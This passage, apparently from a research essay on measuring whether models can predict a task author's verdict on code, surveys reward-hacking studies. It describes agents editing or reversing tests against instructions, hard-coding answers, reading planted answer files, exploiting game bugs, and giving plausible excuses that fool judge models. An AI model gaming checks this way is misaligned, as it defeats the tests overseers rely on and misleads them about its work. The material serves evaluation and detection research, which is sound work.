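A low cheating rate does not show that a model correctly predicted what the author would accept. The model may not have noticed the conflict, or may have lacked the skill to work around it. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero without teaching the models anything about authors. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting contest problems from 92% to 1%. Part of that drop may reflect closer attention to the tests, which the strict prompt asked for, but the prompt also told the model whether to favor the specification or the tests. The loosest prompt asked for a solution that followed the specification and passed all tests, which was impossible, so it is unclear what an author who wrote that prompt would accept.

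A high rate doesn't show the opposite either. In an example from the appendix of *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to repair a function in scikit-learn. It wrote a correct fix and then met an altered test that demanded something Python does not do. The model noted that the demand made no sense and confirmed this with a short script. It then reversed the test, against its instructions, and said so in its final summary. (Agents in a course project, *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, also often acknowledged taking a dishonest route.)

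Claude had understood the task and repaired the library correctly, so a task author who discarded the edited test might well accept the code. Zhong and colleagues count the run as cheating, which is fair for a study of conduct. A study of predicted verdicts has to restore the original tests before labeling the submitted code.

ImpossibleBench comes closest to measuring verdict prediction in its test of judge models. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 records of the runs and asked them to label each run as cheating or legitimate. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The judges were told that the specification took priority and that they should answer "cheating" when unsure, so lenient wording does not explain the misses.

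In one of the misses, a persuasive explanation misled the judge, Claude Opus 4. The task was to make Django, a web framework, use the new names of two database settings in place of the old ones. Claude Opus 4.1 first gave priority to the new names, which was right. After the altered test failed, it gave priority to the old names and justified this as backward compatibility, which the judge accepted. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misread the task, but the code violated the specification either way.

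### Shortcuts that a fixed rule can detect

Judge models become unnecessary if the experimenter controls the shortcut and can log its use. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Alongside each game they gave the agent a simulated file system, and a program checked every action against a fixed rule. The planted shortcuts were of four kinds:

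- a hidden file containing the answer;
- a bug in the game's source code, which the agent could read;
- a file revealing the opponent's instructions;
- a file whose contents went into what the opponent saw.

They ran twelve models on 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games each. On average, a model used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models used the bugs most often, at 34.8%, and tampered with the opponent's input least often, at 3.8%. A model's rate for one kind of shortcut did not reliably predict its rate for another. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, read the hidden answer in 56.3% of runs but never tampered with its opponent's input.

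In a separate experiment with five models, harder games led to more hacking in most cases. Zhong and colleagues instead found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form. The shortcuts may explain the difference, since opening a file takes the same effort however hard the game is, while getting past a wrong test in a large codebase requires some understanding of the code. Roth and colleagues also found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them.

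The rule identifies exactly which agents opened the answer file, but not whether the game's designer would object. It flags even an agent that opened the file while looking around and then played fairly. In the experiment on instructions, the baseline prompt gave only the rules of the game. To test predicted verdicts on such runs, a researcher should first write down what the designer would count as a fair win and keep only the runs in which the shortcut clearly affected the result.

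### Held-out tests, judge models and human review

Gabor and colleagues gave agents an obvious way to hack the tests instead of planting a contradiction. In EvilGenie, an agent gets a hard LiveCodeBench problem and a folder with the testing script and most of the test cases, including their answers, so it can copy the answers or edit the tests. They held back 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, because a program that only stores the visible answers should fail on unseen ones. They compared these held-out tests with judge models and with their own reading of the code.

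Three commercial coding agents each attempted 154 problems: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers judged seven of these to be reward hacks and three to be heuristics, partial methods that work on some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Three incomplete heuristics from Claude Code passed all the tests, including the held-out ones. Some solutions that tried to store answers failed even the visible tests, so a filter that examines only passing solutions would miss them.

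Gabor and colleagues scored the judge models, which saw the problem and the final code, on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. These results are strong, but the 308 submissions contained only 12 confirmed hacks. Human reviewers checked only the 27 problems that an automatic method had flagged and, apart from spot checks, assumed the rest were legitimate, so a hack that fooled every method would not appear in the count.

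The other nine problems already had faulty tests. On the 18 submissions for these problems, each of the seven judges made three or four errors, although Gabor and colleagues regard most of GPT-5's errors as debatable. Two of the nine problems match the two readings of the median test. One asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1, although a vast number of other pairs are valid. The author's answer is one choice among several, like the upper median. In the other problem, the test mistakenly expects an answer containing 0, although the problem demands positive integers. GPT-5 added special logic to reproduce the mistake, and many of the judges failed to flag code of this kind. Gabor and colleagues had not shown them the test cases, so the code could look like an honest error. A model asked to predict an author's verdict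 should therefore see the tests.

On these nine problems, Codex hard-coded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. On the 145 sound problems, they did so at rates of 0.7%, 2.1% and 0%, respectively. Gabor and colleagues contrast this with the altered contest problems in ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. They suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. If so, the models are distinguishing arbitrary conventions from mistakes, but nine problems are too few to establish this, and the two studies gave their agents different instructions.

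### RH-Detect and the source of its labels

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, put 92,761 rows of reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets into a common format. They then tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 pairs of a task and a model's response to it. Each detector returned a probability from 0 to 100 that the response was a hack.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector calls a response a hack when its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hacks but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the fraction of hacks caught against the fraction of clean responses wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking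 gives 1.

AUROC also works for predicted verdicts if acceptable solutions take the place of hacks. The earlier calculation ranked Solution B above A, and A above C. If the author wanted the upper median, only B is acceptable, and the AUROC is 1 because B outranks both others. If she wanted the ordinary median, only A is acceptable, and the AUROC is 0.5 because A outranks C but not B.

The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUROC of 0.962 with all units pooled, and 93.1% accuracy at a threshold of 50. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.960. GPT-5 Nano was the weakest at 0.817 and flagged 35.3% of the clean responses. Most of the six are low-cost models, and stronger ones might do better. Pooling can also inflate the AUROC, because it counts easy comparisons between an obvious hack from one dataset and an obviously clean response from another. When AUROC is computed within each dataset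 and averaged with equal weight, Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 0.943.

Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.960, although it became unavailable before Quan and colleagues could test it on one of the datasets. It also had the highest hack rate of the twelve models that Roth and colleagues tested. The two studies used different tasks, but their results fit the idea that recognising a hack and refraining from one are separate abilities.

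The scores were much lower on MALT and TRACE, two datasets in which agents work through many steps with tools. Among the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 80.2% on these two and 96.1% on the others. GPT-5 Nano, however, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE. Quan and colleagues warn that the comparison is only descriptive, because the datasets also differ in length, in the kinds of hack they contain and in how their labels were checked.

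The 5,021 units come from only six of the eleven datasets, and the labels have quite different origins.

| Dataset | Units scored | Who or what checked the label |
|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | a judge model |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 1,605 | nobody |
| TRACE | 517 | people |
| MALT | 419 | people |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | a fixed rule |
| Matonski's prompts | 100 | a judge model |

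In Jozdien's data, responses count as hacks because the researcher prompted a model to write hacks. In Countdown-Code, a response counts as a hack if and only if the agent removed a particular check from the test file. Of the five datasets not used for the detector scores, two contain multiple-choice questions labeled from an answer key, and a third has 1,367 labels from a judge model and 106 from people. Terminal Wrench and CheatBench, which Quan and colleagues added after the experiments, keep their original labels.

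People checked labels only for the 936 units (19%) from MALT and TRACE. Long records of tool use may be harder to judge. It is equally possible that the other datasets are easier because their hacks were mostly written on request, or because a judge model tends to agree with labels from another model. The data cannot separate these explanations. None of the labels in the table came from the person who wrote the task.

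Constructed cases can also contain traces of how someone made them. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect hacks in five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth. Training raised its AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895 on average across the six held-out datasets, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks. When trained and tested on data from all six datasets, the model scored 0.997. A version trained on the multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on those and 0.492 on the open-ended responses, no better than guessing.

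The near-perfect scores probably depend heavily on cues specific to each dataset. Planted flaws can have the same problem. A single model wrote all of ImpossibleBench's alterations and may have favoured certain kinds of change, which a model trained on some of the alterations could learn to recognise. Testing the trained model on flaws that a different person or model planted, in tasks it has not seen, would show how much of its skill carries over.

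## Building cases from unstated requirements and edge cases

Experimenters have to plant flawed tests, but ordinary tasks already contain gaps because no author writes down everything she wants. Some gaps are harmless because every programmer makes the same assumption. For example, an author who asks for a median function need not say that it should leave the caller's files alone. Other gaps hide a decision that only the author knows about, such as which of two conventions she prefers. A model that expects her to accept a program that deletes files has misunderstood her, but a model that guesses the wrong convention may have reasoned well. Test cases have to distinguish these two kinds of gap, or they will penalise models for not knowing preferences they had no way to infer.

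### The empty list

Suppose the specification of the median task defines the result for even-length lists, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 2.5, and the author's only test checks exactly that. The task doesn't cover an empty list, which has no middle value. Three more solutions pass the test. On an empty list, Solution D raises an error, Solution E returns None (Python's marker for "no value") and Solution F returns 0. The reference solution raises an error with the message "no data".

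| | Solution D (error) | Solution E (None) | Solution F (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author wants an error | accept | reject | reject |
| Author wants None | reject | accept | reject |
| Author wants either, as long as the caller can tell | accept | accept | reject |
| Author knows that the list is never empty | accept | accept | accept |

A reader can infer part of this. Many non-empty lists have a median of 0, so a caller who gets 0 from Solution F can't tell whether the data were missing, and most authors who care about empty lists would probably object. A reader has no similar argument for choosing between an error and None. No reader could guess the message "no data", but the author is unlikely to insist on that wording.

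### Stated, implied and incidental behaviour

Yao and colleagues put these distinctions into symbols. They describe the tests T, the specification P and the reference solution G by the behaviour that each one fixes, and assume that

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". This is their condition for a well-formed task. Whatever the reference solution does beyond the tests then falls into one of three groups:

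- stated behaviour, which the specification requires in words;
- implied behaviour, which follows from the specification together with the documented behaviour of the existing code;
- incidental behaviour, which the specification leaves open.

A solver must implement what is stated and need not copy what is incidental. Implied behaviour is harder because it depends on who is reading. Yao and colleagues therefore distinguish the implicit behaviour that the author intends, B_A(P), from the part of it that a reader can infer, B_R(P). The difference,

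Δ(P) = B_A(P) \ B_R(P)

is what the author wants but no reader could know. To a reader, it looks just like an incidental choice.

If an author requires an error on an empty list, "do not invent a number" belongs to the inferable part and "raise an error, not None" belongs to Δ. If an author would accept either an error or None, the error is incidental and Δ is empty. Both authors could have written the same reference solution, so we could distinguish them only by their verdicts on Solution E.

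Whether a requirement can be inferred also depends on what else the reader can see. If the same file contains a mean function that raises an error on an empty list, a careful reader would expect the median function to do the same. Whoever builds the cases has to decide what the reader may see and give the model exactly that.

Because B_R(P) lies inside B_A(P) by definition, the notation cannot represent a reader who infers a requirement that the author does not have. Real readers make this mistake. For example, a model might decide that a median function must reject lists containing text, and so predict that the author would turn down a solution she would accept.

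### How the TestJack audit works

The audit by Yao and colleagues searches the gap between B(T) and B(P). It covers attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that had already passed a benchmark's own tests. For each attempt, an agent running GPT-5.5 goes through five steps:

1. It builds three copies of the project, one with the attempted patch, one with the reference patch and one with no patch. The unpatched copy exposes official tests that pass without any fix and so prove nothing.
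2. It breaks the specification into single testable requirements, and notes for each one whether the official tests cover it and whether the attempt implements it.
3. It inspects the patch for code that the official tests never run, for signs of reward hacking such as hard-coded answers, and for general defects. To find the last of these it makes small deliberate changes to the code and sees which ones the tests miss, a technique called mutation testing.
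4. It writes a test for every suspected violation. The test must fail on the attempt and pass on the reference solution.
5. It writes a report that ties each defect to the clause of the specification that the attempt broke.

A reviewing agent then discards the tests that go beyond the specification, with instructions not to infer the requirements from the reference solution. If the attempt fails any remaining test, the audit counts it as refuted.

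The two safeguards catch different errors. A test written from the specification could contain the agent's own mistake, such as expecting 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, and running the test against the reference solution would reveal it. A test copied from the reference solution could require the message "no data" even though the specification doesn't, and the reviewing agent should reject it.

Refuting 34.4% of the 4,487 passing attempts lowers the share of all 8,862 attempts that count as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%. The refutation rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written by hand to accept any correct implementation. DeepSWE supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refutations, and the rate across the other four benchmarks together is 18.6%. The overall rate therefore reflects the mix of benchmarks as much as it reflects coding benchmarks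 in general.

Some refutations are hard to dispute. The specification of a task for Navidrome, a music server, asked for a new database column to store the paths of album images. GPT-5.6 Sol never created the column, so its program could not store the paths. The program still passed because the only graded test checked that a folder scan picked up the name of an image file.

Other cases are debatable. In a task for Open Library, a book catalogue, the code had to move users' notes and count those it could not move because of a conflict. The official test had only one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's code reported 1 however many conflicts there were, and it abandoned the whole update if any note conflicted. Yao and colleagues concede that the specification, which described the example as recording "one failure", could be read as allowing this. They base their verdict on tests that include both conflicting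 notes and notes that can be moved.

The person who wrote the task didn't give a verdict in either case, and she might be more lenient than the language model that decided what the specification required. She might merge a patch that misses a rare case and ask for the rest later. She might also reject patches that passed the audit, because it doesn't check for needless length or poor style, which METR's maintainers often complained about.

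The number of refuted attempts also depends heavily on the audit procedure. Yao and colleagues tried a reduced audit on three of the benchmarks, checking a few attempts per task and reusing the resulting tests on all the others. It refuted 1,863 attempts, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, and only 49.2% of its refutations matched the full audit's. They attribute the disagreement mainly to specifications that leave a requirement unclear, because a shared test can fail many attempts without anyone rechecking whether the requirement is fair to each one.

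### Other models as readers

Nobody can directly observe what a reader could infer from a specification, so Yao and colleagues use the evaluated models as readers. If the auditing agent can quote a clause that states a requirement, every attempt that breaks it is at fault. If it cannot, the requirement is implicit, and the verdict depends on how many models skip it. A model skips a requirement when most of its passing attempts fail the test for it. If at most half of the models skip the requirement, Yao and colleagues treat it as inferable and refute the attempts that miss it. Otherwise, they treat it as ambiguous and blame the specification.

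Suppose six models attempt the median task. On empty lists, two usually return 0, three return None and one raises an error. Two of the six miss the requirement "do not invent a number", so ρ is 0.33 and Solution F is refuted. Five miss "raise an error", so ρ is 0.83 and Solution E stands. Both results seem reasonable. But if four models returned 0, ρ for "do not invent a number" would rise to 0.67 and Solution F would also stand under the rule, although the argument against it has not changed.

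Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a clear requirement can look ambiguous when many agents skip it. An agent may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway, since training on tests doesn't reward behaviour that the tests don't check, and agents are often instructed to change as little as possible. Models can also misread a requirement in the same way.

By this rule, 34 of the 128 tasks in the three benchmarks had an underspecified requirement, including 29 of the 113 in DeepSWE. Yao and colleagues report these results only for the cheaper version of the audit, so the results don't show how many of the 1,545 refutations depend on requirements that no clause states.

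They examined two of the tasks closely. One adds a flag to Textual, a toolkit for text interfaces, that records whether a log window is following the newest entries. The specification does not define the flag for windows with automatic scrolling switched off. The reference solution sets it to false in that case, and all 30 attempts set it to true. The other task concerns a program that monitors websites and counts successful checks after an outage. When a site recovers after two successes, the reference solution reports a count of 0 because it resets the counter before reporting, and all seven attempts report 2. Each task's author may have intended the reference solution's behavior or may never have considered the case. Both cases would make good questions for the task authors, because an expert who reads only the task cannot tell which behavior the author wanted.

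The rule has a further drawback for a study of predicted verdicts. It counts a requirement as inferable when most models meet it, so it tends to label requirements that people readily infer but models miss as not inferable. Those cases would best show whether a model understands authors. People's answers are a better test of what is inferable. A researcher could give several engineers the same material as the model and ask them, before they see any solution, what the program should do with an empty list, then ask the author the same question. If most of the engineers give the author's answer, the requirement is inferable. If they don't, and the author still insists on it, it belongs to Δ. If the author has no preference, the choice is incidental.

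### When the tests demand too much

Yao and colleagues start from attempts that passed the tests, so their method finds solutions like C and F, which pass but should be rejected. They leave out tasks whose tests demand more than the specification does. An acceptable solution can fail those tests, and OpenAI looked for such tasks in two audits in 2026.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* covers the 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that o3 did not reliably solve in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject working solutions. These tasks had already passed a careful screening in 2024, when OpenAI created the benchmark by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the 500 that seemed sound.

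The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, some of which may also have unfair tests, so 16.4% is a minimum.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro sorts the defects into four types, which the median task can illustrate:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the specification doesn't mention, such as the words "no data".
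- Underspecified prompts omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer, such as an error instead of None.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. A test with no empty list lets Solution F through.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour, for example by asking for the average of the middle values when the tests require the upper one.

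The agents and the researcher who checked their work judged 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, compared with 34.1% for the panel of five engineers. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark. Where the agents had named a type of defect, the engineers' choices overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The engineers more often gave a task several labels, which is not surprising because the types overlap. For example, a hidden test that requires an error on an empty list is too strict if the error is an implementation detail, but if the error is a real requirement, the prompt is underspecified.

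OpenAI gave its investigating agents the project's code so they could separate true underspecification from ordinary ambiguity, which nearby code and conventions often resolve. This is a better test of what a reader can infer than counting how many models complied.

An author may still reject a solution that fails because the task is broken. Suppose Solution E fails because the hidden tests require an error that the specification doesn't mention. The task is unfair to the solver, and an auditor would rightly call it broken, but an author who wanted the error would still reject Solution E. A researcher who takes reference verdicts from an audit of fairness will therefore get some of them wrong.

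### Why METR found so few

METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of 27 issues, which seems to conflict with the 59.4% figure. But the researchers chose the samples differently, and the reviewers judged different things.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 kept failing. Tests that reject correct code cause repeated failure, so tasks with such tests are overrepresented in that selection. METR used a small set of failing patches from three projects and did not require repeated failure.

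OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged individual patches. If a patch fails the median test that wrongly expects 3 and also doesn't sort the list, OpenAI's audit would count the task as flawed, but METR's maintainers would rightly reject the patch. METR's sample is also tiny, so its rate of one issue in 27 (3.7%) has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 19%.

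Acceptable solutions that fail the tests are rare among ordinary failures, but people building cases can find them much more easily in tasks that strong models repeatedly fail. Researchers should report results on cases from those tasks separately, as they should for cases with planted flaws.

### Edge cases that everybody missed

Sometimes the task author overlooks an edge case too, and her reference solution gets it wrong. TestJack would discard a test for such a case, because the reference solution fails it. Project histories are another source of these cases. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao et al., 2026) searched 35 open-source projects for pairs of changes in which the later one repairs a defect the earlier one introduced. In one pair, a contributor to pytest made the tool recognise Python's isolated environments by a standard marker file. The change passed review,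 but users then found that environments made with conda, a popular package manager, don't have that file. A repair followed 25 days after the original change.

Patel and colleagues started with 11,609 candidate pairs, kept the 492 they could run and verify, and drew a set of 212 from those. An agent gets the project as it stood before the first change and a description of that change, with no hint of the defect. The researchers then run the tests from both changes on the agent's solution. On average across eleven models, agents completed the stated task 60.7% of the time, but completed it and avoided the defect 14.8% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both 24.5% of the time. Agents that were told about the defect resolved 91.2% of the cases, so they mostly could prevent it but did not think of it.

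Unlike the audits, these pairs include a sign from the projects themselves that they wanted the missing behaviour. But a judge model decided which defects a developer could reasonably have anticipated, and another model rewrote the task descriptions. The scores also measure how well agents write patches rather than how well they judge them, and a model might well spot the conda problem in somebody else's patch.

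The maintainers accepted the flawed change in each pair when they merged it, but they would presumably have refused it had they known about the defect. Researchers who use such pairs should specify whether models are meant to predict the recorded verdict or the informed one, which is closer to what the maintainers wanted.

### Scoring a model that asks

When a requirement lies in Δ, it is sensible to ask the author. A test that forces a prediction gives no credit for asking, and a test that gives full credit whenever the model asks rewards a model that never makes a prediction. Two benchmarks from 2026 offer partial solutions.

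*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a model that plays the client and has the full requirements. After the questioning, the researchers freeze what the agent has learned and start two separate runs from that point. In one run, the agent writes the software, which must pass acceptance tests. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, 512 across all tasks. A judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and gives 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is correct but omits something important, and 0 if it contradicts the requirement or gives no useful information. Separate runs keep these questions from helping the agent write the software, since a question such as "what should happen when the list is empty?" would alert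 it to that case.

GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software for 6% of the tasks when it had no client to question, 49% after questioning one, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Its scores on the requirement questions in those three conditions were 41.4%, 71.8%, and 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models when questioning a client, delivering 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions.

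Models still sometimes answered correctly about a requirement but wrote code that failed it. This happened for 6.1% to 7.8% of the requirements, depending on the model. Two of Li and colleagues' examples involve empty data. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna's answer left out what should happen when a search finds nothing, but its program handled the case correctly. In the other, it answered that an empty history is valid and malformed data should raise an error. But its code converted the input to a list, which turned a malformed empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program raised no error. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands a task author should score the answers and measure the code separately.

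The reference answers come from records of conversations between real clients and freelancers, so they are closer to an author's intention than most reference answers. However, GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements, with two people cross-checking, and a model also plays the client in the experiment. A supervising model sent back the simulated client's first draft for 561 of 4,418 questions, and about 10% of those replies were still wrong after review.

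*Take It from Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model asks for clarification when it should. The test uses 349 requests that clients made partway through 44 real projects. A model reads the earlier conversation and the new request, then chooses either to act, stating the resulting requirements, or to clarify, stating what is missing and asking the client a question. According to the reference labels, 312 requests contained enough information to act on and 37 did not.

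Because so few requests needed a question, a program that always acts is right 89.4% of the time. None of the six models reached that. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest at 78.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. Wang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model acts when it should and how often it asks when it should. Always acting scores 0.5 on this measure, no better than tossing a coin. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.67, acting on 82% of the requests that allowed it and asking about 51% of those that needed a question. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.68, with rates of 57% and 78%.

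Wang and colleagues also scored whether a model's question would obtain the missing information, giving zero to a model that should have asked and did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.08 and 0.22. Those scores depend on strict matching by a judge model, and the tested models could not see the project's files, which might have answered some of their questions. Models also helped to label the requests. An automated review changed the number that needed clarification from 43 to 37 before four people checked the results.

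In a study of predicted verdicts, the author can answer the question herself, and the model can predict her verdicts before and after it gets the answer. The gain in correct predictions measures the question's value. For the empty list, suppose that 40% of authors want an error, 15% want None, 30% would accept either, and 15% know that the list is never empty. Solutions D, E and F then have acceptance probabilities of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.15. A model that predicts the more likely verdict for each solution gets 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.30 of the three right on average. If the author explains what she wants, the model should get all three right, so the question adds 0.70 correct verdicts on average.

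Adding the neighbouring function that raises an error on an empty list might shift the shares to 85%, 2%, 8% and 5%. The acceptance probabilities would then be 0.98, 0.15 and 0.05, so the model could expect 2.78 correct predictions without asking a question, and asking would add only 0.22. If the researcher deducts half a correct prediction per question, the model should ask in the bare version of the task and predict without asking in the version with the neighbouring function. She has to fix the deduction before the experiment, because the model should ask in both versions if the deduction is 0.2 and in neither if it is 0.8.

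## Asking the model for its prediction

Once researchers have solutions and reference verdicts, they still have to decide how to put the question to the model, and small changes in the question can change the answer. Take the original median task, where the specification doesn't mention even-length lists and the only test expects 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A reasonable question is:

> Below are a specification, a test and a solution. The person who wrote the specification and the test will read the solution and accept or reject it, depending on whether it does what she wanted. Her decision may differ from the test result. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that she will accept the solution?

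A model could answer the shorter question "Is this solution correct?" from the test or a textbook, without considering the author. The sentence about the test result is deliberately neutral. Without that sentence, a model may treat the test as always right. A stronger hint, such as "the test may contain a mistake", would make the model more likely to discount sound tests too.

### Yes or no, a probability or a ranking

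In the earlier calculation, the author had a 0.8 chance of accepting Solution B, a 0.5 chance of accepting A and almost no chance of accepting C. A model that had calculated these probabilities but was limited to yes-or-no answers would output yes for B and no for C, and its answer for A would be arbitrary. Unlike a yes, a probability would also distinguish B from a solution that every author would accept. A ranking would give the order B, A, C but wouldn't show whether the author would accept any of them.

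Yes/no answers are least informative when the model is overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, then asked a second agent running the same model how likely each patch was to be correct. Hidden tests determined the reference verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates clustered near 100% whether the patch passed or failed, although only 22% passed. A yes/no question would have produced a yes almost every time. Researchers can at least calibrate probabilities by rescaling them afterwards.

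The wording also affects how high the estimates are. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for bugs before estimating, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so it became less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, which separated them better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Asking about bugs is also an imperfect way to predict verdicts, because a task author may accept a patch with a minor bug.

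Asking for a ranking can help when a model avoids stating an honest number. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model configurations to predict their own behaviour, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. Asking directly for a rate gave a correlation of 0.04, partly because models often denied the behaviour. Asking which of two situations would produce the behaviour more often gave 0.22. Asking how often "capable AI agents in general" show the behaviour gave 0.16, which suggests that direct questions did worse partly because they required models to admit to something. A model that judges somebody else's code has nothing to admit, so ranking may help less there.

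Instead of asking a model for its prediction, some researchers use the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used these probabilities to predict whether coding agents had succeeded, and got AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations did better. Its best version reached 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the model and task. But the three models were small and old, and the classifier needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. The word probabilities also came from the agents' own work, so they reflect a model's confidence in its next step, not its prediction of an author's judgment.

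### What the model sees

For the median task, the best prediction depends heavily on the material that comes with the question. The table again assumes that 80% of authors want the ordinary median, 5% want the upper median and 15% have no preference.

| Material shown to the model | Solution A (average) | Solution B (upper) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Specification and the test that expects 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
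| Specification, test and a reference solution that returns 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The last row uses the assumption that an author who wants the ordinary median never writes a reference solution that returns the upper one. The author must then either want the upper median (probability 0.05) or have no preference and have written code that happens to return it (0.03). Only an author with no preference would also accept A, so the chance that the author would accept it is 0.03/0.08, or about 0.38.

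Showing the reference solution therefore makes the prediction easier, but it also changes what the score measures, because a model can do well by predicting rejection wherever a solution's output differs from the reference. In the table, this shortcut gives the more likely verdict for A, but it fails when the outputs differ only in ways authors usually don't care about, such as the wording of an error message. A researcher can test the model with and without the reference solution and report both results. The repository matters too, since neighbouring code can reveal the project's conventions, as the mean function did for empty lists.

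Showing a model a solution does not always improve its prediction, because a plausible solution can be persuasive. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before anyone had written a patch, an agent gave a 45% chance of success, citing the difficulty of finding the exact name of a setting. After reading a patch that in fact failed, an agent running the same model gave 82% because the logic seemed sound.

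A model can write down what the author would reject before it sees the solution it has to judge, just as authors should record their criteria before they see any submissions. If the model lists "returns 0 for an empty list" as a reason for rejection and then predicts that the author will accept Solution F, which does this, the researcher knows that the solution, not the specification, changed the model's answer.

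### Before or after solving the task

Kaddour and colleagues compared an early estimate, from an agent that could read the task and the repository but had no patch, with a later one from an agent that had the finished patch.

| | Patches that passed | Average estimate after the patch | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
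| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before seeing a patch than after. This difference may be due to chance, because with only 100 tasks the confidence intervals are wide (for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after). The models' overconfidence is much larger than the sampling uncertainty.

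Estimates made partway through the work were no better. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on runs that would succeed as on runs that would fail.

These agents were forecasting whether a patch would pass, which depends partly on skill. When the question is what the author would accept, solving the task first creates another problem, because it commits the model to one reading of the task. A model that has just written a median function that averages the two middle values has either overlooked the expected answer of 3 or treated it as a mistake, and it may judge Solution B by the same reading. Solving the task first can also help, because a model may notice the gap in the specification only when it has to write code for an even-length list. Researchers can find out which effect is stronger by asking one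 copy of the model before it attempts the task and another copy afterwards. They need separate copies because a model that has just made a prediction may write its solution to match.

### Its own solution or someone else's

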